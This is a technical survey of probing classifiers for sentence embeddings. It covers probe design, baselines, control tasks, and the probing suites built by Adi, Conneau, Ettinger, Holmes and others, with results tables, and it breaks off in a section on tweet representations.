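# Probing classifiers for sentence embeddings: task design, negative sampling and control tasks

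## What a probing classifier is and what it is taken to show

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small supervised model that learns to predict one property of a sentence, such as its length or whether its main verb is in the past tense, from the sentence's embedding. The embedding is a fixed-length vector of numbers that a larger model, the encoder, produces for the whole sentence. People can't interpret these vectors by reading them, because the coordinates have no labels and different encoders produce quite different numbers for the same sentence. Probing examines their content indirectly. If a simple classifier can predict the tense of new sentences from their embeddings alone, then the embeddings contain information that correlates with tense.

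Belinkov's critical review, *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to 2015 studies of single-word vectors, and credits the groups who worked on sentence embeddings and recurrent networks over the next three years with giving it a stable form. Before that, researchers mostly compared sentence embeddings by using them in large tasks such as sentiment classification, which ranks encoders but does little to explain why one beats another.

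### From words to one vector

The simplest sentence encoder is an average. Start with a table that assigns every word in the vocabulary a vector of, for instance, 300 numbers (word2vec and GloVe are two well-known ways of computing such a table from a large body of text). Look up the vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ of the sentence's $n$ words and take their mean:

$$h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

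Word order is lost, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same embedding. A recurrent encoder, such as an LSTM (long short-term memory network), updates a state vector after each word and outputs the last state as the embedding. A transformer encoder computes a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the context of all the others, and a pooling step reduces these vectors to one. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (2025) describes the two popular choices, which are to take the mean of all the token vectors or to use only the vector of a special marker at the start of the text. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) lists Sentence-BERT, SimCSE, E5 and BGE, all widely used encoders, among those that take the mean, so how averaging affects a vector still matters in practice.

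### The procedure

Here $x$ is a sentence, $f$ is the encoder, $h = f(x)$ is the sentence's embedding, $z$ is the true value of the property being probed, and $g$ is the probe.

1. Take an encoder $f$ that somebody has already trained, and freeze it. Nothing in the experiment changes its weights.
2. Collect sentences with known labels $z$ and compute the embedding $h$ of each.
3. Train the probe on the pairs $(h, z)$, so that its prediction $\hat z = g(h)$ matches $z$ as often as possible.
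4. Measure the probe's accuracy on sentences held out of its training.
5. Compare that accuracy with a baseline.

The encoder stays frozen while the probe is trained. Updating the encoder as well would train it to represent the property in its embeddings, and the score would then describe a different encoder from the one under study.

Baselines are easy to neglect, but a probe's score is hard to interpret without one. Belinkov gives the hypothetical example of a probe that scores 87.8, which could be high or low depending on the comparison. The simplest baseline always guesses the most common label. More demanding baselines train the same probe on simpler embeddings or on the output of an encoder with random weights. For an upper bound, researchers have compared probes with human annotators and with dedicated models that work from the sentence itself.

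Most probes come in one of two forms. A linear probe computes

$$\hat z = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the numbers that training adjusts. Each possible label gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates plus a constant, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A probe with one hidden layer, the smallest kind of multi-layer perceptron (MLP), puts a nonlinear step in between:

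$$\hat z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. This lets the probe combine coordinates in ways that no weighted sum can. The hidden layer also adds many parameters. For a 300-dimensional embedding and eight labels, the linear probe has 2,408 parameters, and the probe with a hidden layer of 300 units has 92,708.

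### Sentence length as a worked example

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016), Adi, Kermany and colleagues tested whether embeddings encode a sentence's length, as well as which words it contains and in what order. They took 200,000 Wikipedia sentences of 5 to 70 words, trained the probe on 150,000, and split the rest between tuning and testing. The probe had to sort the sentences into eight length bins: 5–8 words, 9–12, 13–16, 17–20, 21–25, 26–29, 30–33 and 34–70. Always guessing the most common bin, 5–8 words, gives an accuracy of 20.1%.

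They compared two kinds of encoder, each in sizes from 100 to 1,000 dimensions. One averaged word2vec vectors. The other was an LSTM auto-encoder, which compresses a sentence into a vector from which a decoder network is trained to reconstruct the sentence. They discarded the decoder after training. The probe was a ReLU network with one hidden layer, which had as many units as the embedding had dimensions. They chose this design after trying one, two and three layers.

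With enough dimensions, classifiers predicted sentence length from the LSTM embeddings with accuracies between 82% and 87%. This is not very surprising, since the decoder has to reconstruct the sentence at the right length. The averaged vectors yielded 45% to 65%, which surprised Adi and colleagues because averaging divides by the number of words and would seem to remove all information about length.

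They also tested skip-thought, a recurrent encoder trained to predict neighbouring sentences. It scored 82.1%, about the same as the LSTM auto-encoder. But when they shuffled the words within each sentence, skip-thought fell to 68.2% while the auto-encoder's accuracy barely changed. The two encoders evidently encoded length differently, with skip-thought depending more on normal English word order, and their accuracy on ordinary sentences did not reveal this difference.

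### Why an average gives away the length

Adi and colleagues tested whether the probe predicts sentence length from averaged vectors by detecting words that appear mostly in long sentences. They replaced every word with a random word from the dictionary and ran the length task again. Accuracy fell only slightly, so such words could not be the main cause of the probe's success.

What remains is geometry. Treat the word vectors as independent random vectors with mean zero and expected squared norm $c$ (the norm of a vector is its distance from the origin). The squared norm of the average is

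$$\|h\|^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} v_i \cdot v_j$$

For two different words the expected dot product is zero, because positive and negative values cancel. Only the $n$ terms in which a word meets itself survive, and each contributes $c$:

$$\mathbb{E}\|h\|^2 = \frac{nc}{n^2} = \frac{c}{n}$$

The norm therefore shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the average vector for a 20-word sentence is about half as long as the one for a 5-word sentence. The norm is a weaker signal of length for longer sentences, because going from 5 words to 8 cuts it by about a fifth, while going from 30 to 33 cuts it by less than 5%. Adi and colleagues plotted norm against length for the 300-dimensional averages and found this pattern, with the steepest fall among short sentences.

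Earlier work called the vector norm one of the main reasons a probe can predict sentence length from averaged word vectors, but later work suggests that this overstated its role. *Probing with Noise* (Klubička and Kelleher, 2022) tested averaged GloVe vectors on a task with six length bins, scoring the probe on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.948 on intact embeddings and 0.938 when every vector was rescaled to a random norm but kept its direction. When each vector kept its norm but had its direction randomised, the score dropped to 0.548. The norm therefore carries some length information, but the probe did almost as well without it.

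Real word vectors are not centred on zero, which probably explains part of this. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each token vector as a shared component $\mu$ plus random noise. If $c$ now stands for the expected squared norm of the noise, the average satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\|h\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \frac{c}{n}$$

With $\mu = 0$ this is the earlier result. In transformers $\mu$ is large, so the norm barely changes with length. The noise still averages out, though, so embeddings of longer texts align more closely with $\mu$, and length is encoded in their direction instead of their norm. Particular words may also reveal length, since Klubička and Kelleher used natural sentences throughout.

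Newer encoders do not always encode length better. *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* (2026) reports accuracies of 59.4% for averaged GloVe vectors, 82.1% for averaged token vectors from the transformer RoBERTa, and 58.7% for SimCSE on another version of the length task, using a probe with 100 hidden units. The SimCSE model in that comparison is a RoBERTa trained further to give sentences of similar meaning similar vectors. That training seems to have made length harder to recover. A low probing score is a fault only if the vector is meant to contain the property, and for an encoder of meaning, making length harder to recover is arguably an improvement.

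### What failure and success license

Adi and colleagues started from the premise that if no classifier can learn to predict a property from the vector, the vector does not encode it. They immediately weakened this to "not encoded in a useful way", given how people are likely to use the embedding. The weaker claim is the defensible one, because a failure shows only that one kind of probe failed with one amount of training data. For example, a vector's norm depends on the squares of its coordinates, which a linear probe cannot compute. If vectors encoded sentence length only in their norm, a linear probe would do badly at predicting it, while a probe with a hidden layer could do well. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, accordingly count it as a misuse of probing to conclude from low accuracy that a property is absent.

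Success is harder to interpret. If a probe predicts the tense of the main verb with 90% accuracy, any of three situations could have produced that score. The encoder may have arranged its embeddings by tense, as the experimenter hopes. The embeddings may instead reflect a surface cue that correlates with the past tense in this dataset, such as "yesterday" or a date. Or they may only preserve which words occur in the sentence, and the probe learned from its thousands of labelled examples which verb forms are past. The sorting by tense would then have taken place inside the probe.

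Adi and colleagues' random-word test is a fairly convincing check for surface cues. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (Hewitt, 2019) addresses the worry that the probe learns the task itself. It is a blog post on research with Percy Liang that introduced control tasks, where the labels are random and a probe can succeed only by memorising them. As an analogy, Hewitt notes that one can train a network to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, but nobody concludes that the camera learned to recognise them.

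If an encoder never gives two different sentences the same vector, then every property of a sentence is in principle recoverable from its embedding, and a powerful enough probe with enough data could recover it. It is therefore almost trivial to say that an embedding contains information about a property. A probing experiment can measure how easily the property is extracted, which depends on the probe. Hewitt gives a precise version of the claim being tested, which is much narrower than saying that the encoder represents tense, for example. The claim is that the embeddings have features that predict the property, and that a particular family of functions can find these features after a particular kind of training on a particular dataset. The features must also generalise to held-out examples and predict the property better than those of a baseline representation.

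A probe can show that an embedding contains information without showing that anything uses it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes Harding's distinction between activations that bear information about a property and a system that uses that information to perform its task. Barez and colleagues note that a network can retain information from earlier processing that no later step uses. People often compare sentence embeddings with a similarity formula, usually cosine similarity. This divides each vector by its norm, so, as Klubička and Kelleher point out, the comparison loses whatever the norm encodes. A probe could predict sentence length from the norm with perfect accuracy even though the norm has no effect on cosine similarity.

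### Who relies on probes

Probing is now routine well beyond linguistics. *MMTEB* (2025), a large benchmark for text embeddings, scores encoders on classification by fitting a logistic regression, which is a linear probe, to 8 to 16 embedded examples per label. Researchers who compare language models with brain recordings use probes to describe what the models' layers contain. For example, *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) fits linear probes layer by layer, with 100,000 training examples per task. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained at Google DeepMind on the Gemini model's internal activations to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The company has deployed such probes, which need little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. But probes trained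 on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones, so anyone who took the score on short prompts as proof that a probe had found harmful intent might have discovered the problem only after deployment.

Misjudging what an embedding encodes can also produce false findings about the world. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined an earlier study by Liu that measured how alike Reddit comments were by the average cosine similarity between their embeddings. That study found that conservatives' comments, unlike liberals', became more uniform after late 2022. Its embeddings were averages of token vectors from a transformer, and the direction of such embeddings depends on text length. Lengthening the same comments from 10 to 150 words raised their average similarity by eight times the reported effect. When Liu and Shu replaced every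 comment with a random one of similar length, 81% of the difference between the two groups remained. When they compared only comments of similar length, they found no significant difference with any of three encoders.

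## Building a suite of linguistic properties

Sentence length is easy to label because a program can count the words. Tense and grammatical structure take more work. Researchers have to decide which verb determines the tense of a sentence, label many sentences, and make sure that trivial cues don't reveal the label. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) did this for ten properties in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*. Their tasks soon became part of SentEval, a public toolkit for evaluating sentence embeddings, as Perone, Silveira and Paula (2018) note in *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks*. They ran the whole set of tasks on eleven embedding methods.

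Seven of the ten tasks label unaltered sentences from the source text. In the other three, the probe has to distinguish intact sentences from altered ones, which raises the problem of how to make negative examples.

### Four criteria and a parser

Conneau and colleagues set four criteria for their probing tasks. First, the probe should receive only a single sentence embedding. Adi and colleagues had tested word content by giving the probe a sentence embedding and a word vector and training it to predict whether the sentence contained the word, so the score depended partly on the word vectors. Second, researchers must be able to build large training sets, because an embedding may encode a property nonlinearly and a probe with a hidden layer needs many examples to find it. Third, the task should control for nuisance variables such as sentence length and words correlated with the label. Fourth,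 and most important to them, the properties should be linguistically interesting and range from the superficial to the subtle.

Probing tasks need large training sets, and labeling a hundred thousand sentences by hand for each property is impractical, so the labels have to come from software. Conneau and colleagues took sentences of 5 to 28 words from the Toronto Book Corpus and ran them through the Stanford Parser, a program that assigns each word a part of speech and groups the words into nested phrases. For each task they drew 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for tuning and 10,000 for testing.

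Conneau et al. (2018) describe every dataset as balanced, with equally many sentences per label, but their baselines suggest that this is only roughly true for the tasks with many labels. A probe that always guesses the same class would score 16.7% on six equal classes of sentence length, but they report 20.0%. For tree depth, which has eight classes, they report 17.9% rather than the expected 12.5%. The baseline for the two-label tasks is 50%, as expected.

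### Seven properties of unaltered sentences

For **length**, the label is one of six bins of equal width. The task needs no control for surface cues because it tests a surface property. **Word content** also tests a surface property. Conneau and colleagues picked 1,000 words from the middle of the frequency range (ranks 2,000 to 3,000) and collected sentences that contain exactly one of them, so each sentence has one right answer. The probe has to identify that word from the sentence embedding alone, and the narrow frequency band should limit how much word frequency helps. The task is still hard for a classifier because there are 1,000 labels with about 100 training sentences each.

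A parser represents a sentence's nested phrases as a tree with the words at the bottom, and **tree depth** is the length of the longest path from the root to any word. The task's labels run from 5 to 12. Longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, so a probe could score well by using length, which can be predicted even from averaged word vectors. Conneau and colleagues therefore sampled the sentences so that depth and length were no longer correlated. One of their examples has 22 tokens but a depth of only 5, because most of it is a flat list ("my past, my fears, and my thoughts"). The sampling evidently worked, since a classifier given only the number of words scores 18.1% on this task, against 17.9% for guessing.

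**Top constituents** are the phrases immediately below the sentence node. "Then very dark gray letters on a black screen appeared" splits into an adverb phrase, a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and this sequence is the sentence's label. The 20 labels are the 19 most frequent sequences and one category for all others. Conneau and colleagues describe no special control for this task, and sentence length alone raises accuracy from 5.0% to 9.3%.

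In the **tense** task, the probe predicts whether the main clause's verb is in the past or present tense. In the **subject number** and **object number** tasks, it predicts whether the main clause's subject or direct object is singular or plural. In all three tasks, no word is a target in both the training and test sentences. If "walked" is the main verb of a training sentence, for example, it is not the main verb of any test sentence, so the probe can't succeed just by memorising which verb forms are past. Shi and colleagues used a tense task in 2016 to study machine translation, but it is unclear whether they separated the words in this way.

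The split covers only the target words, though, so the other words in a sentence can appear on both sides of the split. Sentence length isn't controlled either, and the length-only classifier gets 56.5% on tense.

### What the trained encoders scored

Conneau and colleagues trained three encoder architectures on seven tasks and then froze them. The two encoders in the table below are LSTMs that read the sentence in both directions and keep the largest value of each coordinate across all words. One learned to translate English into French, and the other learned to output the parse tree of its input. The averages use fastText word vectors, which were also the encoders' input. All figures are percentages.

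| | Length | Word content | Tree depth | Top constituents | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 20.0 | 0.5 | 17.9 | 5.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Length alone | 100 | 0.2 | 18.1 | 9.3 | 56.5 | 50.3 | 50.1 |
| Averaged word vectors | 66.6 | 91.6 | 37.1 | 68.1 | 89.1 | 82.1 | 79.8 |
| LSTM, translation | 80.1 | 58.3 | 51.7 | 81.9 | 89.5 | 90.3 | 89.1 |
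| LSTM, parse trees | 93.3 | 10.3 | 63.8 | 89.6 | 90.9 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| Estimated upper bound | 100 | 100 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 88.0 | 86.5 |

The tense column is the most suspect, because in practice the task hardly requires finding the main clause, although it was meant to. An average of word vectors has no information about which verb heads the main clause, yet it reaches 89.1%, almost exactly matching the translation encoder. Conneau and colleagues explain this by redundancy. Writers rarely switch tense mid-sentence, and in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb's tense is also the majority tense of the whole sentence. Word vectors encode tense, so their average tracks that majority.

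The two number tasks are better tests of structure. The subject's number matches that of most nouns in the sentence only 75.9% of the time, and the object's only 78.7%. Averaged vectors score a little above those rates. The translation encoder scores around 90%, which a majority rule can't explain, so its embeddings must contain some information about which noun is the subject. That information could be quite shallow, since English subjects mostly come before the verb.

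Averaged vectors also do surprisingly well on top constituents, at 68.1%. Conneau and colleagues conjecture that the average reflects the kinds of words present. A sentence of the type "How long before you leave us again?" must contain a question word and often contains an auxiliary verb, which narrows down the sequence of phrases considerably.

A low probing score does not prove that an embedding lacks the information. An LSTM auto-encoder scored 17.5% on word content, but its decoder has to produce those words from the embedding, so the embedding must contain a good deal of information about them. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the encoder stores it in a form too complicated for their probe to extract. They report a linear probe for this task alone, because with 1,000 labels it consistently beat the one with a hidden layer. On the other tasks, the two kinds of probe mostly agreed.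 One exception was tree depth, where the translation encoder scored 45.7% with a linear probe and 51.7% with a hidden layer.

Architecture affected probing accuracy even when training performance was about the same. A version of the same LSTM that outputs only its last state translated into French slightly better than the version in the table, but scored nine points lower on tree depth, at 42.4%. Encoders trained on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither) retained words much better than translation encoders, 87.3% against 58.3%, but did worse on all the grammatical tasks. During translation training, accuracy on length fell from one pass through the data to the next. Conneau and colleagues interpret this as the encoder losing a superficial feature as it learns deeper ones. The numbers fit that interpretation, but length may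 instead have become harder for the probe to extract.

### When the probe agrees with the parser's mistakes

Several encoders score higher than the bottom row of the table. For the five tasks whose labels come from the parser, that row shows how often the parser was right, based on 200 test sentences per task that one of the paper's linguistically trained authors checked by hand. The parser was right about tense 85% of the time, so a person who identified every tense correctly would agree with only about 85% of the labels.

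The encoder trained on parse trees scored 95.1% on both subject and object number, above the human bounds of 88.0% and 86.5%. Conneau and colleagues call these high scores probably an artifact. The Stanford Parser supplied both the encoder's training trees and the probing labels, so the embeddings reflect the parser's patterns, including its errors. The encoder did not reproduce the parser in full, since it scored 63.8% on tree depth, far below the bound of 84.0%.

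Beating the bound does not by itself prove copying, because each bound is based on only 200 checked sentences and is uncertain by roughly five percentage points either way. The averaged vectors' 89.1% on tense is four points above the bound, which is within that margin, but the parse-tree encoder's excess of seven to nine points on the number tasks is outside it. A milder version of the problem affects every encoder in the table. The probe learns from 100,000 of the parser's labels, so if the parser regularly mislabels some construction, the probe can learn to do the same.

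The quality of a label in such a suite depends on how accurate the annotator is and how carefully the labeled property is separated from the features that usually accompany it. The probe's accuracy directly measures only agreement with the annotator. Conneau and colleagues removed the link between tree depth and sentence length, and could show that they had. For tense, they removed the link between the label and particular target verbs, but the tense could still be determined from the other verbs in the sentence.

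### Sentences generated to order

Natural text is full of such redundancies, and one response is to use artificial sentences instead. Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, wrote a program that generates sentences from a specification. The specification lists an event, its participants, the tense, whether the verb is active or passive, whether it is negated, and any relative clause. Fixed rules then turn it into English. The structure of each sentence is set before the program produces the words, so no parser is needed.

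Ettinger and colleagues built a test of who did what to whom. Given a sentence embedding, a noun and a verb, the probe has to decide whether the noun is the agent of the verb. The professor is the agent of helping in "the professor helped the student", in "the student was helped by the professor" and in "the student that the professor helped was sleeping". Neither the words nor their order is enough to identify the agent across all three constructions. In a second test, the sentence has two verbs and one negation, and the probe has to decide whether a given verb is the negated one. They put adverbs before the verbs so that "not" isn't always next to the verb it negates.

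The design does not meet Conneau and colleagues' first criterion, because the probe needs input identifying the words in question. It is also small, with 4,000 training items, 1,000 test items and a probed vocabulary of 14 nouns and verbs. But it allowed Ettinger and colleagues to hold out whole combinations of words. In the agent test, no noun-verb pair in the test set occurs in training, and in the negation test, the test set uses new adverbs between the negation and the verb.

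Ettinger and colleagues used averaged word vectors to check their generated sentences for unintended cues. Averaging discards word order, so if an average beats chance on a task that requires word order, the sentences must contain other cues to the answer. Averages had scored 70% on Adi and colleagues' word-order task, which used Wikipedia sentences. On the generated sentences, they scored 55.0% for order, 51.3% for agents and 50.9% for negation. Ettinger and colleagues attributed the slightly above-chance score for order to their use of only noun-verb pairs.

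On negation, most of the recurrent encoders did very well. A denoising auto-encoder reached 99.0% and the one-directional version of skip-thought 96.6%. Ettinger and colleagues suspect a shortcut, in which the encoder links a negation to whichever verb comes next. A version of skip-thought that also reads the sentence backwards managed only 74.7%, and the backward pass meets the verb before the negation, so it can't use that shortcut. (Each direction also has only half the coordinates, which may be the real reason.)

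On the agent task, the best score was only 63.7%, and InferSent was at chance with 50.1%. The 2018 suite included the same kind of encoder, an LSTM trained on natural language inference. It scored 80.7% on subject number, slightly below the 82.1% for averaged vectors. So an encoder of this type can do fairly well on a grammatical task with book sentences and still score at chance on a controlled one.

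The two tasks differ, and 4,000 examples may be too few for a probe that must learn how embeddings represent each word in its task. A poor score shows that the probe couldn't extract the agent under fairly restrictive conditions. The generated sentences also differ from the encoders' training data, though Ettinger and colleagues tried to limit the difference by using common words and at most one relative clause per sentence.

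### Holmes and FlashHolmes

By the early 2020s, researchers had created hundreds of probing tasks, but there was little overlap in the models they tested. Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) reviewed 274 studies covering 289 tasks and 161 language models. Even the most popular task, predicting a word's part of speech, had results for only 23% of the models. Their benchmark, *Holmes*, collects 208 English datasets on 66 phenomena in morphology (the form of words), syntax, semantics, reasoning and discourse.

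For every dataset, Holmes applies a linear probe to vectors from the model's last layer. Depending on the dataset, these vectors represent single words or are averages over a phrase or the whole sentence, so a Holmes score only partly reflects the quality of sentence embeddings. Holmes includes Conneau and colleagues' tense task and, like them, classifies it as semantic.

Much of the data comes from annotated corpora such as OntoNotes and the English Web Treebank, so the benchmark depends less on the errors of one parser. Waldis and colleagues also tested the probes in ways that the 2018 suite did not. They trained each probe five times with different random seeds, and the scores varied by 0.02 on average. When they retrained the probes of the smaller models on random labels, the scores were on average 0.31 lower than with the true labels (on a scale where 1 is perfect). A third check measures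 how compactly the probe can encode the labels. These checks show that the probe found a real pattern in the vectors, but they can't show whether that pattern is the named property or something else, such as the majority tense.

Across 59 models, morphology and syntax were easier to extract than semantics, reasoning and discourse. Architecture made a large difference. Waldis and colleagues rank models by how often they beat the others. Among models of up to 220 million parameters, those that read text in both directions, like BERT, won 52% of comparisons, while those that read only from left to right, like GPT-2, won 21%. Llama-2, a left-to-right model with 70 billion parameters, did not match the 110-million-parameter BERT in part-of-speech accuracy on the 20 most common words.

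This result is poor evidence that Llama-2 handles English grammar worse than BERT does. In a left-to-right model, the vector for a word can't reflect anything that comes after it, so "the" at the start of a sentence gets a vector computed from almost no context. Waldis and colleagues give this as the likely cause of the result. The result is still good evidence about the vectors at that place in the network, which matters to anyone who intends to use them as embeddings.

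Holmes also compares models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that makes a language model follow requests. On average, the win rate rose by 10% for morphology and 5% for syntax, and fell by 3% for semantics. Holmes's ranking of models was practically unrelated to that of a benchmark that tests the same grammatical tasks by prompting, with a rank correlation of 0.05 for the same models. Most of the prompted scores were below random guessing, which suggests that they mainly reflected whether a model could follow the instructions.

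Running Holmes on a model with 70 billion parameters takes about six GPU-days to compute the vectors and two days to train the probes. FlashHolmes, a reduced version, keeps 1/32 of the training examples and drops 18 datasets that require a licence. It needs about 3% of the computation, and a model's rank typically moves by no more than about one and a half places. This stability supports using FlashHolmes to compare models, but not relying on its absolute scores, because a probe trained on so little data may miss things that the full version would find.

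FlashHolmes is in regular use. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) applies it to a new encoder that keeps position and meaning in separate parts of its vectors. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) applies it to small, large and compressed language models, and breaks the tasks down by category: 75 for syntax, 67 for semantics, 28 for discourse, and 19 each for morphology and reasoning. Because of this distribution, an average over all tasks mostly measures syntax and semantics.

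*Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) uses FlashHolmes to compare three ways of getting one vector for a sentence from four BERT-family models: averaging the token vectors, taking the vector of the special token at the start, and taking the vector of a random token. In Electra, the average and the start token's vector were almost at right angles, so their cosine similarity was near zero, but their average scores on morphology, syntax and semantics were very close. The random token's vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the average but scored much lower. In RoBERTa, all three vectors were close together, but their scores were not close. Evidently, cosine similarity between two embeddings of a sentence is a bad guide to whether a probe can extract the same properties from both.

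Nastase and Merlo found that scores on the benchmark's reasoning and discourse tasks hardly varied, and they suspect that all of these scores are near the baseline. If so, those tasks do little to distinguish one embedding from another.

### Pairs that differ in one respect

Another way to hold other properties constant is to write sentences in pairs that differ in one property. Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, had the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,000 pairs for each of nine properties, including tense, voice, negation and definiteness. For tense, "The river flows swiftly" is paired with "The river flowed swiftly". Their dataset, LDSP-10, also includes a tenth set of unrelated sentences as a control. They checked a sample by hand and found that more than 99% of the pairs differed as intended and were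 in the right order.

The two sentences in each pair share a topic and nearly all their words. Conneau and colleagues' book sentences lack this control, so their past-tense and present-tense sentences may also differ in other ways. Karwa and Singh averaged BERT's token vectors into sentence embeddings and trained a linear classifier to tell the first sentences of the pairs from the second. They gave it only the coordinates that their statistical tests had ranked as most informative. It scored 94.0% on tense, 93.3% on negation and 96.7% on voice. On the unrelated sentences it scored 50.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

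Minimal pairs remove incidental differences between sentences, but they leave the word that gives away the label. A negated sentence in this set typically differs from its partner by the word "not", so a probe can solve the task by detecting that word. The dataset has nothing like the second verb that Ettinger and colleagues used to make the scope of the negation matter. The pairs for negation and for intensifiers ("easy", "surprisingly easy") also differ in length by one word.

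The sentences in a synonym pair, such as "The music was calming" and "The music was soothing", mean practically the same, and neither has a property that the other lacks, so the label only records which one Gemini wrote first. The classifier still guessed this correctly 70.3% of the time from BERT's embeddings, compared with 52.7% from MPNet's. Most likely Gemini tends to put the plainer or more common word first, so word frequency leaks into the label, though the leak doesn't affect every model equally. The sets for the other eight properties could have the same problem, but their high scores would make it hard to notice.

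### Probes on current embedding models

Most of the encoders discussed so far are either old or were never meant to produce sentence embeddings. In *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025) probed three models that people do use for sentence embeddings, from the E5, MPNet and MiniLM families, using the token vectors before averaging. For MiniLM, a linear probe predicted parts of speech with an accuracy of 0.89 and a nonlinear one with 0.94, while probes with shuffled inputs stayed near chance. Training a model for sentence similarity evidently doesn't erase grammatical information from its token vectors, but these probes don't test whether that information survives averaging. The labels again came from a parser, in this case Stanza.

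In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) probed finished sentence embeddings to answer a question close to Ettinger and colleagues'. They filled the template "the … will … the …" with every combination of 77 occupations as subject, 5 verbs, and the same 77 occupations as object, producing 29,645 sentences such as "the carpenter will see the magician". Because every combination appears, the subject carries no information about the object. They then tested whether linear probes could identify the subject, verb and object of sentences not used in training.

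| | Subject | Verb | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 99.3 | 100 | 96.5 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 99.8 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 99.9 | 100 | 99.9 |

Guessing at random among 77 occupations would give 1.3% accuracy. Plain averages of word vectors are a more informative baseline, since a probe could at best use them to identify the two occupations and then guess between them, for about 50%. The current embeddings clearly distinguish the two orders.

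Zhang and McCoy went on to ask how the embeddings are organised. They fitted a formula in which each word has a vector $f_i$, each role (subject, verb or object) has a vector $r_i$, and the embedding is a linear function of their combined products:

$$h \approx W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_{i} f_i r_i^\top\Big) + b$$

The product $f_i r_i^\top$ is a table of numbers that records which word fills which role, and $\mathrm{vec}$ flattens the table into one long vector. An occupation has the same $f_i$ whether it is subject or object. If embeddings have this form, one can compute a probe for any role from $W$ and the role vectors, without training the probe separately. Probes built this way identified the subject correctly in 89.6% of sentences for ModernBERT and in over 99% for the other two models.

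They also held out combinations, as Ettinger and colleagues had. Seven occupations never appeared as subjects in the sentences used to fit the formula, and seven others never appeared as objects. On sentences with these new combinations, the formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with 97% on ordinary test sentences. It could roughly predict the embedding of a sentence with "professor" as its subject without having been fitted on any such sentence.

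These results don't show that the agent problem of 2018, where the best encoder got 63.7%, is now solved, because all the sentences in the template are active and have the same shape. The subject is always the second word and the object always the last, so a probe that identifies the occupation in second place would score exactly as well as one that identifies the subject. Ettinger and colleagues' passives and relative clauses separate the agent's role from its position, because the agent can come second, last or in the middle. Zhang and McCoy did not test the embedding models on such sentences.

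## Building a suite of social properties

A parser can work out a sentence's tense and tree depth from its words. Social properties concern who wrote a text, to whom, or what happened next, such as how old a tweet's author is, whether the tweet is a reply, and how soon somebody answered it. This information lies outside the text, so the labels come from a platform's metadata, the rest of the conversation, or what authors report about themselves. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) notes that researchers have probed for such attributes much less than for syntax and semantics.

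A low score is harder to interpret when the labels come from outside the text. A careful reader can find the tense of a main verb, so if a probe can't predict it, the problem is in the embedding or the probe. But a product review may contain no clue to its author's age, in which case no embedding of the review could either. Surface cues, which can include the topic of a text, are also a problem here.

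### Thirteen properties of tweets

Ganesh J, Gupta and Varma adapted Adi and colleagues' approach to tweets in *Interpreting the Syntactic and Social Elements of the Tweet Representations* (2016). Their suite had eight properties, two of them social. They extended it to thirteen in *Interpretation of Semantic Tweet Representations* (2017). Eight of the thirteen concern the text, such as its length, its capital letters, and which words, hashtags and named entities it contains. They classify the other five as social.

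Two of those five, mention count and mention position, fit the definition above loosely. Mention count is the number of words in the tweet that start with "@", and mention position is the place of the first such word. A program can compute both from the text, just as it can compute length, although a mention names a person. Both tasks use 200,000 tweets from a dataset on user profiles.

The remaining three tasks need a record of the conversation, which Ganesh J and colleagues took from an existing collection of Twitter conversations. In the is-reply task (75,008 examples), the probe predicts whether one tweet is a reply to another. In the reply-time task (31,669), it predicts how many minutes passed before a tweet got a reply, with the times grouped into bins and only replies within an hour counted. In the word-repetition task (37,504), it receives a word and the first tweet of a conversation,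 and predicts whether that word will be the most used in the rest of the thread.

The probe is a single softmax layer. Ganesh J and colleagues applied it to nine representations that they computed without using the labels:

- a bag of words, with weights for 50,000 sequences of up to five words
- a topic model (LDA) with 200 topics
- averaged GloVe vectors from two billion tweets
- DSSM and its convolutional variant CDSSM, which were built to match search queries with documents
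- Paragraph2Vec, whose vectors help to predict the words of a text
- skip-thought, with 4,800 dimensions
- Siamese CBOW, which averages word vectors optimised for the same objective as skip-thought
- Tweet2Vec, which reads a tweet character by character and learned to predict its hashtags

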